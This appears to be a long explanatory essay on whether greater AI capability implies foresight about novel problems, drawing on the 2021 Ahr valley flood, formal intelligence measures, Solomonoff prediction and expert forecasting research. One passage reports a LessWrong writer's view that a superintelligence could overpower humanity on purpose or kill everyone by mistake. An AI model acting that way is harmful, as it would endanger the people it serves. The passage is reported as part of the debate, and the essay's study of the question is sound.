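# Does greater capability bring foresight about new problems?

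## What is meant by capability, foresight and a novel problem

A superintelligence is an AI system that would greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The term has had this meaning since at least the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Many people who expect such a system also expect it to take over problems that humans have not solved. They often assume that a more capable mind will also foresee new problems, including ones no human has thought of, and prepare for them. This may be true, but it is not obvious, because solving problems and foreseeing them could be separate abilities.

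Whether capability brings foresight matters because some arguments and plans rely on future AI to deal with risks. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), a philosophical paper, describes and rejects an argument for letting known risks such as climate change grow worse in the short term because a superintelligence will then solve them. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes leading AI laboratories as planning to do their safety work just in time, with future AI systems at the centre of the effort; the plans it cites date from 2022. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, lists destructive technologies that nobody has concretely anticipated among the coming challenges. If capability does not bring foresight, a superintelligence could solve every problem people give it and still miss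 one that nobody has identified.

Some people hold that foresight is part of intelligence, others that someone can know a lot and still lack foresight, and others that the future is too unpredictable for intelligence to help much beyond a point. They disagree partly because they use these words differently, so the terms need definitions before anyone can weigh the evidence.

### Capability

Capability is how well a system performs across many tasks, usually summarised in one score. A prominent score for AI models is the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research organisation Epoch AI collects models' results on dozens of benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and uses them to estimate a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark. The slope measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected result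 on a benchmark is 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), so a model is expected to score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A model gets a high C by doing well on hard benchmarks.

The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Methodology* page sets it at 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and 150 for GPT-5, a 2025 model. On the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI, which has a difficulty of 145.4, the formula predicts that a ten-point increase from 140 to 150 would raise a model's score from 25% to 72%. The highest score on the scale has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

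Epoch likens the index to an IQ test, weaknesses included. A highly specialised model may get a low score despite excelling in its own field. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They concede that no single number cleanly captures capability and say they chose one for simplicity. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than the paper's fit predicted on a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on one that involves images. The index may also miss foresight, because benchmark tasks are already posed, usually with a marking scheme. A talent for noticing problems that nobody has posed can affect the index only indirectly, if at all.

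### Foresight in four steps

Foresight has four steps: noticing a future problem that nobody has posed, estimating how likely and how serious it is, making a plan, and acting on the plan before it is too late.

Things went wrong at all four in the July 2021 flood in the Ahr valley in western Germany. The flood killed 134 people there. Rhein and Kreibich (2025), in *Causes of the exceptionally high number of fatalities in the Ahr valley*, call it unprecedented only in the subjective sense that local residents and authorities had never experienced a flood of that severity.

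The valley had flooded severely before. According to Deutschlandmuseum's *Flooding in the Ahr Valley*, chronicles report some 70 severe floods there in 500 years. A photograph in *Das Ahr Hochwasser im Juli 2021 die Wiederholung von 1804* (2023), published in the local yearbook Heimatjahrbuch Kreis Ahrweiler, shows a house in the village of Dernau with marks for the floods of 1804 and 1910. Yet the official hazard map for an extreme flood was based on flow records that began in 1947. A planner could use the map to look up how far the water would reach in an extreme version of the floods since 1947, but nothing on it would prompt them to ask what the flood of 1804 would do to the valley as it now stands. Missing that question is a failure to notice, because evidence of the earlier flood was on display in the valley.

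Even if the planner does ask, the estimate can be wrong. Before July 2021, the official figure for a once-in-a-century flood at the Altenahr gauge was 241 cubic metres per second, according to the yearbook. The reconstructed flow for the 1804 flood is 1,090, more than four times as much. Vorogushyn, Apel and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical and hydraulic analysis of flood hazard in the Ahr valley, Germany*, found that including historical floods greatly changes the estimated flood sizes, though even then the few largest floods did not fit the theoretical curve well. A planner who took 1804 as the worst case would still have underestimated the severity. The water at Altenahr reached an estimated 7.29 metres in 1804 and about 10.2 metres in 2021, although researchers assume the flow was similar.

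A plan can fail because it was made for a similar but different danger. Before a slow river flood, people have time to check the heating or save belongings in the cellar, and standard advice suggests doing so. In a flash flood, even a little water can press a cellar door shut. Rhein and Kreibich found that 11% of the fatal accidents indoors happened in cellars, though this does not show that anyone went there because of the advice. They want flash flood warnings to say plainly that people should stay out of cellars. Authorities also use the official hazard maps to decide whom to evacuate, but 75% of the deaths in the Ahr valley occurred outside the mapped zones.

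The fourth step is acting in time. In the 1920s the regional government planned flood defences on the Ahr, but the expansion of the nearby Nürburgring race track delayed them and nobody ever built them. Officials had completed the first three steps but not the fourth. A century later, on 11 July, the German meteorological service began to warn of the storm. A forecast 24 hours ahead put the peak at 5.74 metres, which was far too low but still two metres above the 2016 flood, the previous record for measured flow. The district issued a flood warning in the early afternoon of 14 July. Around 16:00 the water reached a campsite at Dorsel whose residents, newspapers reported, had received no warning. The call to evacuate in Altenahr came at 23:09 and covered only the 50 metres on either side of the river. The peak arrived there within two hours.

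This was harder than it looks in hindsight. The forecast was more than four metres too low, so the people in charge that evening did not have every relevant fact, and some of the surprise was nobody's fault. In *Improving flood risk management by reducing surprise* (2015), a summary from the German Research Centre for Geosciences (GFZ), the hydrologist Bruno Merz and colleagues attribute surprise partly to limits on what anyone can predict about complex floods and partly to biases in how people perceive risks and make decisions. More intelligence might well reduce the biases. It cannot overcome a true limit on prediction, although a better forecaster may find that more is predictable than people thought.

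### Degrees of novelty

A novel problem is one that past cases do not show how to handle. Researchers who build test environments for AI have needed a stricter definition. *NovPhy* (2023), which describes one such environment, reports the definition used in a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Under that definition, a situation is novel if it violates implicit or explicit assumptions in an agent's model of the world.

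The mildest form of novelty is a new instance of a known kind. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) describes a system that has learned the class "animal" from dogs and chickens and then meets a tiger. The tiger is new to the system but still fits the class, and some of what holds for dogs will also hold for tigers. A cloudburst of unfamiliar size is new in the same way. In 2014, one overwhelmed the sewers of Malmö, Sweden. Rain that heavy returns about every 135 years on average, compared with 24 years for the city's previous bad storm. Direct damage was €66 million, up from €6 million in the earlier storm.

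Even this level causes trouble. *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* (Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues, 2022), the source of the Malmö example, compares 45 pairs of floods or droughts, each pair in the same place and on average 16 years apart. In 71% of the pairs management had improved by the second event, so societies do learn. But in seven pairs the second event was much more severe than the first, and almost all of those did more harm despite the improvements. This is partly because levees and reservoirs stop working beyond a design limit, and partly because people usually prepare only after a disaster. Bigger floods do more damage however good the planning, so the comparison does not show how much harm better foresight would have prevented. There were also two successes, on the Danube and in Barcelona. In Barcelona, direct damage fell from €33.6 million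 in 1995 to €3.5 million in 2018, although the later storm was somewhat worse. Neither place faced an event far outside its experience.

A break in a familiar trend is a harder case. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) points out that a change in probabilities alone can count as novelty, even without a new object. For example, if once-in-a-century rain begins to fall every 20 years, the river, the houses and the rain are all familiar, but estimates of how often such rain falls are wrong if they rely on the old records. The paper uses the term "ignored novelty" for cases in which the world or the agent's observations have changed and the agent does not treat the change as new. This is a failure at the noticing step of foresight.

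The most novel problems are those that nobody has conceived. Giving a current example would mean that somebody had conceived it, so examples must come from the past. No planner on the Ahr in 1804, for instance, could have listed a power cut among the effects of a flood. *RAPid-Learn* (2022) defines a novelty more strictly, as something the agent cannot work out from its own reasoning or experience, which makes foresight impossible by definition. The weaker condition, that nobody has conceived the problem, leaves open that a better reasoner could have.

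Which of these levels of novelty a problem belongs to depends on the observer. A resident of Altenahr could see the 2021 flood as unprecedented, while a historian would recognize it as a repeat of earlier floods. A more capable mind that knows more of the record and can reason through more steps might therefore find fewer problems at the most novel level than humans do, though how many fewer is disputed.

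### Three readings of "implies"

"Greater capability implies foresight" can be read as true by definition, so that a system without foresight would not count as more capable. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a system that exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest. If anticipating problems is one of the domains where it exceeds them, it has superhuman foresight by definition. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* contrasts such systems with what the philosopher Susan Schneider calls savant AI, which surpasses humans in some areas, falls far below them in others, and could lack foresight entirely. Bostrom's definition excludes savants, but "virtually all" permits exceptions, and foresight could be one. Even superhuman foresight may be inadequate where humans do badly. A system could have ordered the evacuation on the Ahr an hour before the authorities did and still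 have been too late for the campsite.

The claim that greater capability brings foresight can also be about what tends to happen, and then the evidence has to be statistical. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) note in *Is Capability a Liability?* that larger language models tend to do better on almost all tasks, but they study a class of forecasts on which more capable models do worse. One such class does not refute a tendency, but it is a reason to check before using a capability score as a measure of foresight. This kind of evidence also becomes outdated quickly. The models they studied scored from 114 to 155 on the Epoch index, and Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page now gives 173 as the best score of any model.

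The claim may instead be about what an extremely intelligent system could foresee. *The Power of Intelligence* argues that even unbounded cognitive ability would not bring unbounded skill in the world, because some things, such as the behaviour of a human brain, can be predicted only up to a point. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* takes the opposite view, that limits on prediction hardly seem to restrict what AI could do in practice. Tests of existing models can't settle this, because today's models could forecast badly and their successors well, or the gains so far could level off at a limit that no one has reached yet.

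### Scoring a forecast

Researchers can score estimating more easily than the other three steps. They check whether a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance, for example, happen about 70% of the time. They also compute the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. Exaggerating makes the average score worse. If the true chance is 0.8, a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.16 on average, and a forecast of 0.95 scores about 0.18.

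Calibration alone is not much of an achievement. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 0.3 every morning is perfectly calibrated and has an average squared error of 0.21. A better forecaster says 0.9 on a quarter of the days and 0.1 on the rest, and is right about both probabilities. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but distinguishes the days when rain is likely from the days when it isn't, and has an average squared error of 0.09.

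Two measures related to the Brier score matter for AI models. ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasts about real events, uses a Brier Index, which reverses the scale so that higher is better. Epoch AI explains that 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to forecasts that cover the whole range of possible values for a quantity such as a river level.

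None of these scores measures whether a forecaster notices a problem, since somebody has to write the question before anyone can forecast it. The Brier score also barely penalizes ignoring rare disasters. If a flood has a 1% chance each year, a forecaster who says 0.01 every year gets an average penalty of 0.0099, while one who says 0, and so sees no reason to prepare, gets 0.0100. Over a hundred years, the expected difference adds up to 0.01, less than the 0.04 penalty for a single forecast of 0.8 that comes true.

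## The view that foresight is part of intelligence

People who hold this view argue that a system cannot be good at reaching goals unless it is good at anticipating what will get in the way, so whatever makes it more capable also gives it more foresight. The informal version of the argument is based on what intelligence does, and several mathematical versions are more precise about what does and doesn't follow.

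### Prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building a superintelligence would be lethally dangerous, define intelligence by the work it does. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare it to an engine. A rocket engine has almost nothing in common with a hamster's muscles, but both are engines because both turn other kinds of energy into motion. In the same way, they count as intelligence anything that does the work of predicting what will happen and steering events towards some outcome. Steering includes planning and avoiding obstacles.

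This definition covers most of foresight. Estimating how likely a problem is counts as prediction, and planning for it and acting on the plan count as steering. Noticing a problem that nobody has posed doesn't obviously count as either, but it may be part of steering. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that good prediction requires steering, because a predictor often has to design experiments, change plans when the apparatus turns out to need stronger magnets, and choose what to think about next. If so, a mind that chooses well what to think about should eventually think about the problems that matter.

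They also favour scoring a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, because the Brier score barely penalises ignoring rare disasters. If a flood has a 1% chance each year, a forecaster who says 0.01 gets an average penalty of 0.056 a year, and one who says 0.0001 gets 0.092. One who says 0 gets an infinite penalty as soon as a flood comes. Developers train AI models to predict with this kind of score, which pushes the models to give rare events realistic probabilities. This works only for events that appear in the data, because a forecaster who says 0 gets a perfect score over a record with no floods.

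Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a critical review of the book, objects that prediction and steering remain separate skills. A weather model that can run experiments will forecast better than one that can't, but this doesn't mean it can control the weather. The objection only partly applies to foresight, since people can be moved out of a valley before a flood without anyone controlling the weather. But it is a fair warning that the first two steps of foresight don't guarantee the last two, since people may not be evacuated even when the flood forecast is accurate.

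The standard illustration of steering is Stockfish, a chess program that plays better than any human. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* that they could not predict its moves, because that would take someone at least as good at chess, but they could easily predict that it would win. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Belief in Intelligence* uses a similar example with the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Applied to foresight, the argument is that nobody can list in advance the problems a superintelligence would spot, or how it would get around them, but people can still predict that it would reach its goal.

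Chess supports this view. Most games soon reach a position that nobody has played before, and Stockfish still plays well because it works out the consequences of possible moves. Yudkowsky and Soares add in a footnote that the rules of chess settle everything, but no player, including Stockfish, can see all that follows from them. A stronger player sees more of it. Some surprises outside chess are similar. Houses in the Ahr valley had flood marks from 1804, and a mind that thought harder about those marks could have worked out much of what a similar flood would do in 2021.

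Other surprises come from rules that nobody knows, and thinking harder about the known rules will not always reveal them. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, a wiki page on the theory of powerful AI, describes human psychology as a "rich" domain and says that rich domains probably have properties people do not know. A superintelligence might discover such properties, but it would have to observe evidence of them.

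Yudkowsky and Soares also mention in passing that Stockfish beats its human opponent whatever the human tries, short of turning Stockfish off. The program anticipates almost everything within chess, but it has no foresight about being turned off because it searches only through chess moves.

Defenders of the view can reply that Stockfish is narrow, while a superintelligence is general by definition. A chess program such as Fritz falls short of Bostrom's definition, as Wikipedia notes. The definition surely covers forecasting and strategy. The argument therefore has to be about systems that achieve many different goals in many different settings, and there is a proof of sorts for those systems.

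### Why reaching many goals takes a model of the world

Arbital describes reasoning backward from a goal, across several fields of knowledge, as a mark of advanced agents. For example, an agent that wants Z, and knows that Y causes Z, X causes Y and W causes X, starts with W. Any of these steps can fail. An agent that occasionally reaches Z may have been lucky, but one that reliably reaches Z and thousands of other goals must in some sense have known which steps were likely to fail.

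Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned this intuition into a theorem. Their world consists of a finite number of states, and each action in each state leads to another state with some fixed probability P. They give the agent goals made up of as many as n steps in sequence, and call it competent if it succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. They then prove that anyone who can watch the agent's choices can work out every P from them, with an error of at most

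√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method is to offer the agent either-or goals. For example, suppose a sluice gate jams on 20% of attempts. The agent can first press the left button, in which case it succeeds if the gate jams at most k times in 100 attempts, or the right button, in which case it succeeds if the gate jams more than k times. A competent agent presses right when k = 5, because more than five jams are almost certain, and left when k = 50. It switches somewhere near k = 20, so the 20% figure can be inferred from the switching point, even if nobody gave the agent a model of the gate.

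The error shrinks as the agent gets better (smaller δ) or manages longer goals (larger n). Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action need not contain any such model. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average. Competence over long horizons thus requires accurate expectations about what actions lead to, and I wouldn't expect any formal argument to offer better evidence for the view.

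The theorem is much weaker for rare events. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the agent handles goals of about a hundred steps and does nearly as well as the best possible one. For an outcome with a probability of 50%, the error is at most about 7 percentage points. For an outcome with a probability of 1%, it is at most about 1.5 points, which is more than the probability itself. An agent that treats the outcome as impossible is therefore still within the bound. To guarantee an estimate within a tenth of the true 1%, n would have to be about 22,000. Many disasters are low-probability transitions, and Richens and colleagues note that a less than perfect agent need not have learned some transitions of this kind.

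The original proof assumes that the probabilities never change, which excludes trend breaks, and that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes disasters that nobody can undo. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the world and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions but keeps the fixed probabilities. The resulting estimate is less accurate when the agent acts at random.

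An agent needs more knowledge to cope with a changed environment than to pursue new goals in the same one. Suppose two quantities always move together. An agent can plan well without knowing which one causes the other to change, until an outside influence changes one of them. Richens and colleagues use a case like this to show that an agent can be optimal for every goal in its present environment and still lack the causal knowledge it would need in a different one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the related design point that a world model has to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose. A new problem may involve properties that the model left out because no earlier purpose required them.

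### A formal measure of intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence for any agent whatever. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they describe it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then write this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E.

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
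- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count most.
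- Υ(π), the total, is the agent's intelligence.

Legg and Hutter's formula has no separate term for planning, but agents that plan score higher because they earn more reward in environments like the playground slide, one of Legg and Hutter's examples. In round k, an agent at the bottom of the slide can rest for a reward of 2^(−k−4), or climb for no reward and then slide down in round k+1 for a reward of 2^(−k−1). An agent that looks only one round ahead always rests and earns 1/16 in total. An agent that looks two rounds ahead climbs whenever it can and earns 1/3, more than five times as much.

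None of this guarantees foresight in any particular environment, because the measure is a weighted sum. An invented case with three environments shows why.

| | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Environment 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Environment 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Environment 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Weighted total | | 0.76 | 0.64 |

Agent A is more capable by this measure, even though it does badly in the third environment, which could be the one that contains an unfamiliar danger. B would rank higher if the third environment had more than a third of the total weight.

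A defender of the view could say that A is just not very capable yet. This reply is good but limited. A high enough total does rule out a serious weakness. For example, an agent with a total of 0.95 must score at least 0.75 in the third environment, even if it is perfect in the other two, because that environment has a weight of 0.2 and a lower score there would reduce the total by more than 0.05.

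With the real weights, though, an agent could fail in many environments and still score very high. An environment that takes 100 bits to describe, about enough to store twelve letters of text, has a weight of less than 10^(−30), so an agent could earn nothing there and its total would hardly change. Such failures are possible, but this doesn't make them likely, since skills that work in many environments usually carry over to others. Legg and Hutter expect an agent with a very high score to do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones, which is far short of doing well in all of them.

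The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify them with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a paper on making decisions with missing data, endorses the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that principle, there is no obvious reason to give complicated dangers so little weight.

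Legg and Hutter accept that an intelligent agent can fail. In their example, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player wins the note by saying "Yes" and loses it by saying "No". By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player has learned to say "Yes", but at the thirteenth "Yes" the man shoots the player. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said "No" and lived. Legg and Hutter still consider "Yes" the intelligent answer, because they define intelligence as choosing what is most likely to work given what one knows. On their definition, failing to foresee a danger that gave no warning is not evidence of low intelligence. That is a reasonable definition, but it means that even a highly intelligent agent may not survive such a danger.

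### The ideal predictor and its errors

The agent with the highest possible score on this measure, which Hutter named AIXI, considers every environment that a computer could simulate. It predicts using a method that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The method starts with every computable explanation of the data and gives each a weight of 2^(−K). It drops or downgrades explanations as the data contradict them, then takes a weighted average of the remaining explanations' predictions. No computer can run it exactly, because no program can calculate K in general, but it serves as a model of a mind with unlimited power to reason.

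Solomonoff's predictor gives every computable problem some probability from the start, so it never meets one it hasn't considered, and evidence can always raise that probability. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains why this is valuable. Under Bayes's rule, a hypothesis that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. A planner who has never thought of a problem has in effect given it a probability of zero.

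Solomonoff also proved a remarkable limit on how wrong the predictor can be. Consider a sequence of 0s and 1s. At each step, take the difference between the probability that the predictor gives to a 1 and the true probability, and square it. The expected total of these squared errors, over the whole infinite future, is at most

(ln 2 / 2) · K(μ),

or about 0.35 times the complexity of the true process μ in bits. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, give the limit as K(μ) ln 2, because they add up the errors for both symbols. If the probabilities of 0 and 1 sum to one, the two errors are equal, and counting only one of them halves the limit. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) states the result with the factor of one half.

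If the true process takes 1,000 bits to describe, the predictor's total expected squared error is at most about 347. The predictor can be completely wrong a few hundred times, but after that it must be almost perfectly right forever. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this bound the key result that justifies using the method for long sequences of low complexity.

The word "long" matters because the limit applies to the total error and does not restrict when the errors come. Chernov and colleagues note that nothing useful can be said about how accurate such a general predictor will be at a particular moment. They also describe a predictable failure, which happens when a long run of identical symbols ends. For example, a sensor on a levee might read 0 every day while the levee stands and 1 every day after it fails. If the levee stands for 10,000 days, about 27 years, the predictor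 will typically put the chance of failure the next day at around 1 in 10,000 or less, ignoring a constant factor. If the levee was in fact certain to fail that day, the predictor's error is almost 1, the largest possible, just when people needed a warning. This is consistent with the theorem, because the limit for a process like this is more than 4. The predictor will learn from the next few readings that the levee has failed, but that is too late to warn the people behind it.

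The predictor already has all the reasoning power there is, so more of it would not have helped, but more information might have. Chernov and colleagues prove further limits on future errors, and these limits shrink as the past data reveal more about the process. In one of their examples, a predictor sees the same large, random-looking picture again and again. Solomonoff's original limit would allow millions of errors, because the picture takes over six million bits to describe. But after one look the predictor knows nearly everything it needs, and the new limit takes this into account. An inspection report on the levee could reduce later errors in the same way. A superintelligence that had read every inspection report in the world would surely be surprised less often than people are, but how much less often would depend on whether anyone had recorded the evidence that mattered.

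### Better than people and good enough

The best reply to these examples is that, by definition, a system superior to people in every domain is also superior to them at foresight. In a demanding version of this idea, Arbital calls an agent "efficient" if it never makes a mistake that a human could predict. Such an agent would anticipate any tactic a human has thought of. In the Ahr valley, it would have taken account of everything a local historian or hydrologist could have warned about, so nobody could have improved on its judgement by adding their own.

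I find no fault in the logic — but the definition does a lot of the work.

The definition specifies what a superintelligence would be like, but not whether the systems developers build will be superintelligences in this sense. A commenter on the Arbital page complains that it seems to switch between extremely powerful agents and an intermediate stage, in which AI systems are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. A system at that stage could excel at some tasks and still have poor foresight, so its foresight can't be inferred from the definition. Whether real systems develop this unevenly is an empirical question, and the forecasting record of AI models is part of the evidence.

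Even a system that fully meets the definition is only guaranteed to be better than people. The comparison with Stockfish is misleading here because a chess player only has to be better than the opponent to win. A flood forecast has to meet a fixed standard, such as a correct warning six hours ahead, and a forecaster can beat every human and still fall short of it.

On some problems, extra ability helps little or not at all. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a careful human does. Arbital also describes problems that have one good solution and no partly good ones to guide a search towards it, and accepts that an advanced agent might do no better on these than a person. Chaotic systems such as the weather may limit the benefit of extra ability in a different way.

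A system can be much better than people at noticing dangers and still not be good enough, especially when there are many dangers and missing any one of them would be ruinous. Suppose there are ten dangers, and that noticing one doesn't affect the chance of noticing another. If people had a 50% chance of noticing each danger, they would catch all ten about once in a thousand tries. A system with a 90% chance of noticing each would catch all ten about 35% of the time. That is about 350 times as often as people, but the system would still miss at least one danger about 65% of the time. To have a 90% chance of catching all ten, it would need about a 99% chance of noticing each.

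## The view that knowledge and foresight come apart

The calculation about ten dangers assumed that a more capable system notices each danger more often. Some people doubt even that. They think intelligence is a collection of abilities, so a system could be far better than people at most of them and still be poor at foreseeing problems. Part of their argument is about AI directly, and the rest draws on people and institutions that knew a great deal but failed to foresee a problem, or foresaw it and failed to prepare.

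### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject what they call the linear model. This model, common in discussions of AI progress, ranks all minds on one scale, with narrow programs such as chess engines at the bottom, humans higher up and superintelligence at the top. Their definition of intelligence is close to Legg and Hutter's, but they deny that there is one right way to weight the different environments. Someone could list every type of task, weight each one and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally reasonable list would give a very different number.

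They also think people wrongly generalize from humans to AI. Among humans, skill at IQ-test puzzles may go along with a wider set of skills. At best this is a correlation within one species, so an AI model with an above-average IQ score won't necessarily have the other skills.

This is why Chilson and Schwitzgebel distinguish familiar from strange intelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it resembles human intelligence, either in what it does or in how it does it. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and AI is stranger than both. Image classifiers, for example, recognise objects under a huge range of conditions but make mistakes no person would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. Some critics conclude that the classifiers understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point to experiments suggesting that the classifiers respond consistently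 to features people can't see, and they compare the mistakes to optical illusions in humans.

On this view, people's sense of which abilities go together may not apply to machines. A hydrologist who can calculate how fast water will rise in a street would probably also think of the people in the cellars, but a machine that does the same calculation might not.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that one bizarre failure doesn't show a lack of general intelligence, any more than one excellent result proves it. By the same reasoning, one missed danger wouldn't show that a system has poor foresight. They also give no reason to expect foresight in particular to be a weak spot. They show only that nobody can infer good foresight from other abilities without evidence about how those abilities are related.

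Some evidence of this kind exists for language models, and it favours the opposing view. Researchers use factor analysis to test whether a single hidden quantity could explain why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac in which the average correlation between tests was 0.73 and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks, in which one factor accounted for 75%.

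These relationships are strong, but they have exceptions. In Ilić and Gignac's study, the average loading on the general factor (roughly, a benchmark's correlation with that factor) was 0.81. If scores follow bell curves, this means that the more capable model does worse on a given benchmark in about one pair of models in five. Some abilities are much less closely related. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found positive correlations between all the benchmarks it compared, but the correlation between writing code and answering hard general-knowledge questions was only 0.04.

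Reversals become rare when the difference in capability is large. With the same correlation of 0.81, a model three standard deviations above average in general capability would almost certainly be above average in the other ability too. A superintelligence would be much further ahead than that. The factor studies would therefore be a reason to expect good foresight from it if foresight is as closely tied to the general factor as the average benchmark is, and if the pattern continues far beyond existing models. Neither is known, and benchmark results are weak evidence about the ability to notice problems.

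### Learning by failing

*Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, a LessWrong post, gives a reason to expect trouble with novel problems specifically. It relies on the difference between knowing that something is true and knowing how to do something. In the comments, the writer argues that practical skill is what matters, and that theoretical knowledge mostly comes from people trying things and recording the results. If a superintelligence attempts something radically new, there will be no existing knowledge to help it, because nobody will have tried it before.

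The writer doesn't find this reassuring, because a superintelligence could easily overpower humanity on purpose and could also kill everyone by accident. For example, it might make a mistake in very advanced physics that people couldn't recognise in time.

One commenter replies that recorded facts contain a lot of unused know-how. Data that people already have might show how to do something that no one has ever done or thought of doing. The flood marks in the Ahr valley are a modest example.

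Another commenter expects mistakes to almost disappear at extreme levels of superintelligence, because such a mind would learn from simulations. It would model atoms to simulate molecules, molecules to simulate cells, cells to simulate humans, and humans to simulate the world. This needs less data than one might think, because a million identical molecules share the same parameters, which the mind has to learn only once. The commenter's one exception is that a superintelligence can't simulate an even smarter one without in effect building it.

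The reply about unused know-how is convincing for problems that could be predicted from facts already recorded. Simulation would require much more, because knowing how every molecule behaves doesn't tell anyone where the molecules are. The second commenter also thinks the first human-level AI may be a good engineer but a bad strategist. The commenter therefore accepts that such systems may be knowledgeable but poor at foresight when people first rely on them, and the remaining dispute is about how long that weakness would last.

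### What experts could foresee

Researchers have tested whether knowledge gives people foresight. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes a study, published in 2005, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that Tetlock gave each expert three possible outcomes and asked how likely each one was on a scale from 0 to 10. For example, a question might ask whether a country's economy would grow by less than 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or more than 3.25%. The project ran for almost 20 years so that Tetlock could see which outcomes occurred.

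*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert forecast slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. According to a summary by the investment research site CXO Advisory, specialists did about as well in their own fields as professionals from other fields, though both groups beat university students.

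Tetlock rejects the claim, often made by people citing the study, that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. The comparison with chance is unfair partly because of how the questions were designed. Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that no question offered an absurd option such as growth of a million per cent, so experts got no credit for knowing, unlike a chimpanzee, that such things won't happen.

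The comparison between specialists and outsiders is more informative, because both groups chose between the same options. The outsiders were well-informed professionals, so the result suggests that the benefit of knowledge for forecasting levels off, not that knowledge is useless. Gardner and Tetlock think this happens once someone knows about as much as an attentive reader of a good newspaper, and that a doctorate or a Nobel Prize adds very little after that.

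How the experts thought mattered more than their qualifications or their access to classified information. Tetlock divided them into hedgehogs, who applied one big idea to everything, and foxes, who combined many ideas and doubted their own conclusions. The hedgehogs' forecasts were less accurate than random guessing would have been. According to Collins, when events gave the experts reason to change their minds, foxes moved 59% as far as the rules of probability required and hedgehogs only 19%. The hedgehogs' knowledge was of little use because they changed their forecasts too little in response to new facts.

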